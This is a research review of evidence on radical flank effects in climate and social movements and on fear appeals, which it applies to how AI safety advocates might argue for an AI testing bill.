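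We can't conclude that the protest caused the change, because people were not randomly assigned to notice it. COP27, the United Nations climate conference, ran from 6 to 18 November. Anyone who followed the climate news that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and perhaps thought more about environmental charities too. Social Change Lab replies that if the news explained the change, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with growing support for climate policies, which it did not. This check is sensible but not decisive, because people can warm to a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy. Social Change Lab also concedes that asking about both groups one after the other may have made the contrast between them starker than it would be in daily life.

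Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth. The rise in awareness would therefore predict a rise in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. So even if the link is entirely causal, growing awareness of the protesters would account for about a third of the rise, and something else, quite possibly the conference, for the rest.

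Support for policy matters more to someone who wants an audit law than public feeling towards a charity, and the results for policy support are less encouraging. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policies, though this weak relationship could be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). The average may also hide a split. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil went with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified with it only weakly. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared people's overall levels of awareness (*p* < 0.001), but not in the changes over the fortnight (*p* = 0.14), so much of it may reflect differences that existed before the protests.

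In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined whether such a week matters in the long run. They followed Just Stop Oil from its founding in 2022 until March 2025, when it announced the end of its disruptive protests, using newspaper coverage and opinion polls, including some of their own. The group got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, and most of it was hostile. In the *Daily Mail*, which wrote about the group most, roughly a third of the articles that mentioned it used words such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot". Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group.

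Public concern about climate change stayed about the same. Just Stop Oil failed to get its demand across to most people. In an informal survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it was asking for. The press did cover the subject of its demand. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, and it tended to follow coverage of the group, sometimes with a short delay. In the months when Just Stop Oil was most in the news, however, reporting focused on the group itself, and coverage of licences did not keep up.

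The extra attention to licences did not increase support for banning them. In May 2023 more people favoured a ban than opposed it, but by July the balance had reversed, mainly because Conservative voters had moved. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, was calling the Labour Party, which opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments, especially about dependence on Russian energy, moved these voters and the protests did not, because so few people knew what the protesters wanted. That explanation seems right but incomplete. Shapps could hardly have used the line if Just Stop Oil had not existed, so the protesters may have contributed to the shift by giving him a group to link Labour to. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started.

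Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy, but they leave open how it affected support for the wider movement. Their study has no comparison group, so other events in British politics during those three years could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

### Two climate groups in the German press

Germany had a similar pair of groups. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised marches, while Last Generation's members blocked roads from 2022, often by gluing themselves to the tarmac. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) collected 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning national outlets. They used a language model to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for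 Future. On a test sample, its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with one another.

They define a flank effect in an unusual way, by comparing how attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation with how they changed after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. This affects how to read the results. The table gives the change in the odds that a reader's comment took a more favourable view of Fridays for Future, for every ten articles about either group in the previous 30 days.

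| Comments at | After ten articles on Last Generation | After ten articles on Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 7% higher | 10% lower |
| Right-leaning outlets | 5% lower | 4% higher |

The radicals therefore seem to have helped the moderates among readers who were already sympathetic and hurt them among those who were not, a split similar to the one in the British survey. Journalists became less favourable to Fridays for Future after a run of stories about it, but their attitude hardly changed after stories about Last Generation. As a result, for every ten recent articles, the odds of a more favourable article about Fridays for Future were 20% higher if the ten had been about Last Generation than if they had been about Fridays for Future. A moderate group hoping that radicals will improve its press would be disappointed, though it might benefit when journalists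 write about the radicals instead.

These shifts lasted weeks. Mayrhofer and colleagues found no dependable gain for Fridays for Future from Last Generation's arrival or total coverage. The one lasting effect they found was negative. In comments at left-leaning outlets, the odds of a favourable view rose by 14% for every hundred articles about Fridays for Future but by only 7% for every hundred about Last Generation. Their method may also understate the harm on the right, because they count only changes in the trend. Comments at right-leaning outlets became markedly less favourable to Fridays for Future after Last Generation started its blockades, but in a single drop. But Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks of the first blockades and energy prices soared, so commenters had other reasons to lose patience with climate activists.

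People who comment on news stories are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. They are probably more partisan than most voters, though perhaps no more partisan than people who call a legislator's office.

Road blockades may have been a bad choice in Germany. Hendrik Meyer, who studies climate communication, suggests in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* that Germans may have seen obstructing the "sacred cow" of the car as a moral transgression, much as people elsewhere see violence. The same article summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen of research on radical flanks. The review found that radicals usually raise or lower support for moderates, and are more likely to lower it when there is violence.

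### Laws and officials' decisions

Most of this research measured donations, headlines or opinions. Chenoweth and Schock did measure what happened to governments, but the fall of a dictator is a different outcome from a committee passing a bill. Evidence about laws and officials is thinner, and the best known comes from Haines, who argued that militants also helped produce the great civil rights laws. In Morgan's account, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two other major acts during a racial crisis, when many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting slow, legal methods. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so Haines concluded that officials had chosen moderate demands over radical ones.

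This argument from bargaining pressure is plausible, but the dates fit only some of the radicals. Haines's examples include the Black Panthers, who formed in October 1966, after all four acts had become law. The argument therefore has to rest on earlier militants, such as the Black Muslims, and on unrest in the cities. It also covers only one short period, in which a president was assassinated and his successor won a landslide. Either event could have moved votes in Congress.

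A study of Texas comes closer to an ordinary legislative campaign. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) examined organised women's efforts from the late 1950s to the early 1970s to add an equal legal rights amendment to the state's constitution. They conclude that conflict within the movement helped. One group publicly distanced itself from more radical feminists, which, according to Chenoweth and Schock's summary, gave moderates an opening to appeal to the political elite. Texas adopted the amendment in 1972. This is one successful case, chosen with the outcome known, and other states passed similar amendments in those years. Still, it suggests that moderates benefit from a radical flank only if they act on it, as this group did by distancing itself. That would be awkward for an organisation like the Future of Life Institute because it would have to distance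 itself from its own campaign.

When Just Stop Oil ended its protests, it claimed victory because the Labour government that took office in 2024 had adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences. Labour had already taken that position in opposition, and Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the protests. The group's influence is easier to trace in tougher laws against protest, which Conservative ministers justified by citing the group and police then used mainly against its members. But the group was not the only cause of those laws, since 63% of the public supported new restrictions on tactics such as road-blocking before Just Stop Oil became known. An AI movement that used blockades might likewise prompt laws against blockades before it prompted any laws on AI.

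Some research covers larger samples of legislation but does not separate radical protesters from moderates. Waging Nonviolence describes research on 20 years of protest and lawmaking in Belgium across 25 issues, which found that large protests made legislation more likely. Berglund and colleagues cite work on the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in which protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the protesters had political allies. These findings are better evidence on whether protest affects policy than on whether radical protest helps moderates pass legislation.

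The best evidence on how officials respond to radical flanks comes from *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023), which studied decisions on licences for new hydroelectric plants in the United States from 1987 to 2019. Opponents, who ranged from environmentalists to anglers, used both moderate tactics such as formal complaints and radical ones such as protests. The study found that this combination hurt companies' chances of getting a licence when regulators had a lot of freedom to interpret the law, but helped them when regulators had little.

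Their explanation is that a regulator with wide discretion has to answer to the public for the result. Protesters can make the agency look incompetent or captured by industry, and the agency can then respond respectably by way of the moderates' formal objections. An official who only applies a detailed statute has less to fear from a protest and less room to give way. The study covers many decisions and measures what officials did rather than what people thought of the activists, so it is more relevant to policy than most of the opinion research. But the regulators also differed in ways other than their discretion, and activists may have saved their protests for the projects they most expected to stop or most feared they would fail to stop.

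If the pattern carried over to AI, radicals would help moderates more after a testing law passed than before. If the Hawley and Blumenthal bill left the Department of Energy wide discretion over approvals, protests could make the department more willing to accept a careful technical objection to a particular model. Legislators who foresaw this might give the department less discretion or vote against the bill.

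## Experiments on radical flanks

Observational studies leave open whether radicals changed people's opinion of moderates or merely appeared while it was changing. Experimenters can settle this by randomly choosing who reads about the radicals. They usually invent the groups too, so that nobody starts with an opinion of them. The cause of any difference in opinion is then clear, but participants read a few paragraphs instead of years of news, and they give their opinions within minutes.

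### Two invented movements

Simpson and colleagues recruited 2,772 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for one experiment on animal rights and another on climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The first group had four versions, which differed in its demand and its tactics. The second group was moderate, and everyone read the same description of it.

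In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either kinder factory farms or an end to all human consumption of animals. Its peaceful version held marches and teach-ins. Its radical version blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and in some cases its activists advocated violence. The moderate group held demonstrations with singing and speeches. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its peaceful version organised marches and teach-ins, while its radical version damaged energy companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and ran local training programmes.

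When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale. Each gain is about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). If half the public backed a group and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise its backing to about 56%. Participants in the climate experiment also became more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded in much the same way, which is encouraging for a bill that needs votes from both parties.

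Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues think that seeing the group as less radical led participants to identify with it more, which then increased their support. The data fit that order, but the researchers measured these attitudes without manipulating them, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

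The researchers also found slight evidence of assimilation in the climate experiment. After reading about violent radicals, participants assumed that more of their fellow citizens approved of the moderates, and this belief was associated with greater support. When the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support was negative. Some of the dislike for the radicals apparently spread to the moderates, but other effects outweighed it.

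Every participant read about a moderate group alongside either a radical group or another moderate one, so the experiments do not show how much support the moderate group would have had alone. The gain was also in support for a group, not for a policy. Simpson and colleagues did ask about climate policies, mainly to check that radical tactics did not reduce support for them. They found no reduction, but they report no increase either. A radical flank might therefore increase support for a group lobbying for an AI testing bill without winning the bill any more votes.

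### Tactics against demands

The radical demand helped the moderates much less than the radical tactics did. In the animal rights experiment, it made participants identify more with the moderate group (*P* = 0.011) but did not significantly change their support for it (*P* = 0.717). In the climate experiment, it had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured about the moderate group, including identification (*P* = 0.170) and support (*P* = 0.707). The table gives average support for the moderate group after each version of the animal rights experiment.

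| What participants read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Most people who campaign on extinction belong in the third row. They make an extreme claim, and often a radical demand, but they hold lawful marches, publish letters and write books. Moderates gained 0.22 points in the third row compared with the first in one experiment, and 1.75 in the other. With roughly 280 readers of each version in the first experiment and 410 in the second, differences that small could easily be chance. The largest gains are in the second row, where a group uses blockades or vandalism to pursue a modest aim, and AI politics has few groups like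 that. So the best-known evidence for a positive radical flank effect doesn't directly cover a call to ban superintelligence, let alone a statement that AI may kill everyone.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public judges a group more by what it does than by what it says. Tactics are things a group has done, while it may have written its mission statement to make a good impression. If they are right, warnings of extinction should also do little for moderates, since warnings are only words. A bill to ban superintelligence might count as an action, at least to legislators who had to vote on it.

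The finding is less secure than it appears because the tactics differed more in radicalness than the demands did. On a 100-point scale of radicalness, participants in the climate experiment rated the peaceful tactics at about 26 and the violent ones at 72. They rated the two demands at 40 and 66, so even the moderate demand seemed fairly radical to them. If support for moderates rises in proportion to how radical the other group seems, the more radical demand should have added about 2 points of support. The published averages are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3. A lawful group with a radical demand may well help moderates a little, but testing this would require a larger experiment or demands that differ more.

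The demand did clearly reduce support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, calling for an end to the consumption of animals cut support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The demand reduced the radicals' support about twice as much as their tactics did, and did not measurably increase support for the moderates. Moderates can ignore that loss when the radicals are a separate organisation, but the Future of Life Institute can't, because it is both the radical and the moderate group.

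A survey experiment on protests with a right-wing extremist flank found a similar difference between the effects of conduct and belief. Violence by the radical faction made people feel worse about the protesters and more willing to ban the group's future demonstrations, but the presence of radicals with an extremist ideology had no significant effect. The harm to the protesters as a whole is what one would expect if people judge a crowd by its worst members, even if they view a peaceful group more favorably when a separate rival is violent.

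### A large effect that did not replicate

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested the effects of violent groups in Britain and the United States before Simpson and colleagues published their results. The 485 British participants read a made-up newspaper article about a university that was cutting the sustainable food at its catered events. One protest group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. Depending on the version of the article, the other group, SuperGreens, either campaigned just as politely or harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration at which a security guard was injured.

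Support for PlanetVeg, which included willingness to donate or join a protest, rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when it was presented beside the violent version of SuperGreens. That increase is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found.

In the American study, 455 people read about two groups that wanted to ban fracking in Uintah County. The radicals' demonstration turned into a riot, and they vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment at a fracking site. This time the moderates' gain, from 3.56 to 3.83, was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.156). The comparison clearly hurt the radicals, whose support averaged 2.70 when the other group was also violent but 1.91 when it was peaceful.

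Dasch and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. The American article said that the groups had been one movement until they split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. A common origin may make it harder to admire one group for differing from the other. If so, AI groups that share founders or funders have more to worry about than groups that share only a cause. But the two studies also differed in country, issue and type of violence, so this explanation is a guess.

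The American moderates did gain among participants who were already sympathetic to environmental causes (*p* = 0.019), but not at all among those who were resistant. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.107), so the result does not establish that radical flanks work only on people who already partly agree. The British study could not test this idea, because only 6.8% of its participants scored at or below the midpoint on environmental sympathy.

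These results also cast some doubt on Simpson and colleagues' explanation that radicals help by making moderates look milder. If that were right, PlanetVeg should have seemed less extreme beside the violent group. British readers rated it slightly more extreme, at 2.32 against 2.08, though they supported it more. American readers saw no difference. People may simply have been relieved to find a group they could side with.

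To settle the matter, Sebastian Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, first planned to repeat the American study, but calculated that detecting such a small effect would take 615 people in each group. Dasch and colleagues had used about 150, and the budget was too small for the 1,230 people needed in total. Kane therefore repeated the British study, which had found a much larger effect, on 127 Americans. The violent group made almost no difference to support for PlanetVeg (0.03 standard deviations, *p* = 0.86) or to how strongly people identified with it.

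| Experiment | People compared | Gain in support for moderates (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03 (could be chance) |

Kane's sample is too small to show that there is no effect. With 127 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.50 in Britain but compatible with 0.14. Kane mentions other possible explanations, including that the original sample was more female and more conservative, and that many participants ticked only one of the two answers to a comprehension question. Still, a moderate group should expect an effect near 0.14 from a violent flank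 and treat the British figure as an outlier.

### Keeping a distance

In all these experiments the moderates ignored the radicals. In reality, reporters soon ask moderate groups whether they condemn the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment (one with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance), tested how the moderates' response affects support for them. The 1,407 participants were non-activist Austrian adults who resembled the population in age, gender and region. A radical climate group raised support for a moderate one only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The benefit disappeared when the moderates endorsed those actions.

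Participants saw moderates who kept their distance from radicals as less radical, and identified with them more. This is the contrast effect again, but here the moderates had to distance themselves to get it. The result also fits the Texas campaign for an equal rights amendment, in which one group's public break with more radical feminists seems to have helped. The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that radicals and moderates in AI safety can quietly divide the work while praising each other in public.

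The Austrian moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. An organisation that wants audits could easily condemn a firebombing, as PauseAI did. Distancing itself from lawful campaigners who want a ban would be different, because it might have to say that their demand is wrong or their fears are exaggerated. If it shares those fears, it would be giving up its own warnings of extinction to avoid being associated with the campaigners. None of these experiments shows whether the public would reward that.

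A German experiment tested reactions to groups that people already knew. In June 2023, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people one of three news reports about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first, protesters demonstrated in a park beside the ministry. In the second, they blocked the street next to it, and in the third, angry bystanders used force against them during the blockade. Support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence. Feelings towards Fridays for Future, the moderate group, did not change, nor did people's readiness to vote for any of the main parties.

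So radical tactics neither helped nor hurt the moderates here. One reason may be that Germans had already seen months of blockades on television, and a single news report could hardly change what they believed. Among people who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said, wrongly, that the activists had blocked a street. The sample was also younger, more male and further to the left than the German population, although Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern in the groups it underrepresented.

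Most people have probably never heard of any AI safety group, so their first encounter with one may affect them the way the invented groups affected Simpson's participants. As AI safety groups become better known, the German result may become the better guide, and each new protest would then have less effect.

### Whether dislike spreads to the cause

Radical activists do more harm to a moderate group's bill if they reduce support for the whole cause than if they only make themselves unpopular. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their prior views. The experiments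 did not include a moderate group alongside the radical one, so they measure how extreme tactics affect support for a movement when nobody else speaks for it.

More recent work on climate protest has found mixed effects. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on research by Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and colleagues. They described either a rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint to 178 Australian psychology students and then to 511 British adults. Both samples considered the disruptive activists less moral than those at the rally and supported them less. In the British study, however, the disruptive protest increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it, and Nylund found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement.

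The result surprised Nylund, who suggests that people may separate climate change from climate activists more readily than other causes from their campaigners, or that the issue is now so widely recognised that support for it is hard to weaken. Neither explanation is reassuring for AI. If people know of a danger mainly through the activists who warn of it, they have less reason to separate the two.

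In Nylund's research, participants judged a blockade of a fossil fuel company's headquarters much as they judged one at a shopping centre, though the researchers had expected the company to be a more acceptable target. This is a reason to doubt that the public would forgive a blockade just because it was outside an AI company.

A much larger experiment contradicts the optimistic part of Nylund's findings. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared protests of varying extremity, including a peaceful march, in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Extreme tactics reduced support for both the movement and policies to limit climate change. A sample that size can detect losses that a study of 511 people would miss. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of policy support, and neither did Joly and colleagues, who found that Germans rated protesters'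 demands the same whether or not the protesters had blocked the road. Taken together, these studies suggest that extreme tactics do little or nothing to increase support for policy and sometimes reduce it.

### Extreme proposals without activists

Every demand discussed so far came from a group. In six survey experiments published in 2017, a political scientist left out activists and tested only whether an extreme policy changes how people see a moderate one. Participants considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme policy on one side. Seeing the extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it.

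There was no evidence that participants' own positions on the issues changed, so the effect looks like contrast rather than persuasion. This is the closest experimental evidence for the hope that a call to ban superintelligence will help an audit bill, because the extreme element is a proposal rather than a disruptive or destructive protest.

This result and Simpson and colleagues' finding that radical demands did not help moderates could both be right. Their participants judged organisations, whereas these participants judged policies, which are easier to place on a single scale. A proposed ban might make an audit bill look milder without improving the reputation of the group that wrote the bill. That would be a good outcome for an advocate who cares more about the bill than about the group, and it makes the case for radical demands somewhat stronger than the better-known experiments suggest.

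There are reasons to be careful about applying this result to AI policy. The participants were choosing between two moderate policies, but a senator considering an audit bill can also choose to do nothing. The policies also fit a familiar scale from liberal to conservative. AI regulation doesn't fit that scale, as the partnership of Hawley and Blumenthal shows, and a legislator who doesn't see audits and a ban as points on one scale has less reason to compare them. The effect shouldn't reach people with very firm views either, since a conservative who wants no regulation at all will still find the moderate conservative policy closer to their own position. The size of the effect varied between samples, perhaps because some participants read the survey more attentively than others.

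### From survey participants to legislators

None of these experiments tested an AI group. Applying them to AI means assuming that people would react to a dispute about superintelligence as they do to disputes about meat, fracking and fossil fuels. That assumption may be roughly right for contrast, which psychologists regard as a general feature of judgement. It is less likely to be right for how much people identify with campaigners, because participants already knew what environmentalists were and whether they liked them.

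These results probably favour the moderates, both because of timing and because the experiments had no opponents to lump the two groups together, as Grant Shapps did with Labour and Just Stop Oil.

According to the University of Hamburg, Chamberlain and Madsen's review found that a disliked radical group can still help moderates, provided that people find its concerns understandable and do not think it has crossed a moral line, for example by hurting someone. SuperGreens injured a security guard, yet PlanetVeg gained from it. But the experiment ended a few minutes later, before the university could have banned both groups or a newspaper could have asked PlanetVeg whether it had known. This may explain why violence looks less harmful in these experiments than elsewhere.

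Legislators differ from these participants in more than expertise. A survey participant can view a moderate group more favorably without consequences, while a senator who does so may have to answer to donors, party leaders and the companies that the bill would regulate. This suggests that the experiments overstate how much radicals can help moderates in Congress. But the participants also had no power to concede anything, so the experiments would not capture any effect of bargaining pressure.

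## Experiments on frightening messages about climate and health

The radical flank experiments varied what activists did and demanded, but not how frightening their claims were. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether scaring people makes them stop smoking, get vaccinated or look after their teeth. Climate researchers took up the question later. These results are relevant to how the advocate chooses to open the meeting, regardless of what other people are saying outside it.

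### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they face if they ignore its advice. A leaflet about tetanus, for example, can try to convince readers that the disease is serious (severity), that they could catch it (susceptibility), that the vaccine prevents it (response efficacy) and that getting vaccinated is easy enough (self-efficacy).

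In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. People who believe something effective can be done tend to do it. People who don't believe this still want to stop feeling afraid, so they avoid the message, disparage it or decide the threat isn't real. A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone and that the remedy is an annual audit might find it easiest to dismiss the advocate as a crank.

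An older theory holds that fear helps only up to a point, beyond which people become defensive. If that were right, a warning about bioweapons might be frightening enough to work, while a warning about extinction might be too frightening.

### The average effect, and what changes it

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared a frightening message with something less frightening. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. That is about twice what moderates gained from a radical flank in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Assuming a bell curve as before, this shift would raise agreement with the advice from 50% to about 61%.

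Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfire on average. Even messages that offered no assurance that anything could be done had a positive effect, which contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. But in 21 samples from studies that used at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (−0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24). An advocate who warns of extinction instead of a plague may therefore gain nothing from the added fear, though the range is wide enough to allow a useful gain or a harmful loss.

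Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later analysed 158 comparisons and found a similar average of 0.31. Most of their data came from the earlier collection, so this is closer to a reanalysis of the same evidence than to a replication. They added a distinction between telling people that an action works and telling them that they can take it.

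| Feature of the message | Effect with it | Effect without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends an action that people take once, not repeatedly | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Says that the recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Says that the audience is able to take the action | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

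These comparisons are mostly between different experiments, so something else about the experiments could explain the differences. Still, it makes sense that the third row matters more than the fourth, because most people know how to call a senator's office but are unsure whether it would achieve anything.

The effect of a frightening message can depend on whether it says the remedy works. In an HIV experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter, one version of the message said that condoms can prevent infection, while another warned that people can become infected even while using one. According to figures listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear strengthened people's intentions by 0.76 with the reassuring version and weakened them by 0.19 with the discouraging one, though each figure rests on only 30 people. A campaigner who says that AI will probably kill everyone and that audits could not prevent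 it is sending a similarly discouraging message about an audit bill. The damage may be limited mainly to losing the extra support that a convincing account of audits could have won. Across all the experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed, messages that cast doubt on the remedy had an effect of 0.23, about the same as messages that did not mention whether it worked.

About 80% of the messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis concerned health, which makes the results less encouraging for AI policy. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, based on 11 comparisons. The researchers saw no clear difference between topics, so the gap is not firmly established. But AI policy is more like environmental policy than cancer screening, in that one person's action does very little to protect that person.

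Even in health, researchers know much more about what people say after seeing a frightening message than about what they do. *Appealing to Fear* found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study in the review measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

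Individual messages can also backfire, even if fear appeals in general do not. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to show the danger of going unvaccinated, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

### Dire messages about climate change

The best-known evidence that dire warnings backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Both also worked with Simpson on the radical flank experiments. They reasoned that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that strikes the innocent threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the catastrophe isn't coming.

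*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the study's first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article about global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science. The dire ending increased scepticism among students who believed strongly in a just world.

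The second experiment had 45 online participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences saying that justice often would not prevail. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that scepticism about climate change was 29% higher in the first group, and willingness to reduce one's carbon footprint was 21% lower.

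This is weak evidence for an often-repeated rule. The hopeful article in the first experiment was less frightening, but it also told readers that something could be done, so the difference may have come from response efficacy rather than the amount of fear. The comparison reported for the second experiment was between people who had unscrambled different sentences, not between people who had received dire and mild messages. A sample of 45 people is too small to measure anything but a very large effect with confidence.

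Later experiments were much bigger and found smaller effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was "doom and gloom" material about the consequences of climate change. Others included a scientific consensus message and writing a letter for a child to read in the future. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

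The gloomy material increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The information was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, and participants only had to say they would share it. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gloomy material reduced policy support among people whose belief in climate change was very low to moderate (up to about 65 out of 100). Few participants were in this group, since average belief was 85.7. The researchers also had to estimate people's initial beliefs because they had not asked about them, so this reduction is less certain than the rise in sharing.

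In the last task, participants could search through numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed, up to eight, funded the planting of a tree. People who had seen the gloomy material completed fewer pages than the control group. Despair may explain this, but so may the length of the survey, because the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and participants may have had limited time. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy one did not.

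LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) summarises a field experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, in which more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff saw advertisements for a local talk. Urgent instructions drew more engagement than polite invitations, and pictures of climate impacts such as flooding did better than pictures of protests. The experiment suggests that alarm gets attention, although urgent instructions aren't always frightening and clicking on an advertisement is very different from voting.

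It also suggests that people are poor judges of what will move them, because earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version. Experts may not be much better. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted effects on tree planting. These findings are a reason for modesty in the dispute over AI strategy, where Soares, Leicht and others rely heavily on their own sense of how audiences will react.

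### Changing the reason for a policy

Most fear appeal experiments compare a frightening message with a milder message or none. An advocate for the testing bill, however, usually has to choose between warning of extinction and warning of another danger. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) came closer to testing that choice in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total, they justified climate policy by the climate risks it would reduce, its economic benefits, its health benefits or the stronger communities it would build. They measured support for government policy, people's own intentions to act and their readiness to be active environmental citizens.

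The reason given made almost no difference to any of these. The alternative reasons did not help even with their main intended audience, people who doubted that climate change was serious. In one experiment, these people's support for policy seemed to fall when they read something other than the usual climate argument, although this could have been chance. These results contradict an earlier study whose wording Bernauer and McGrath had partly copied. They also go against advice that McCright and colleagues (2016) quote from other communication researchers, which is to choose frames that suit each target group's values.

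Many of the people who did not think climate change was serious still supported government action on it. If AI is similar, a legislator does not have to accept an argument about extinction to support a testing bill, and advocates may be wasting effort by trying to win that argument first.

Other frames have done slightly better. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first tried to replicate three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. It then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

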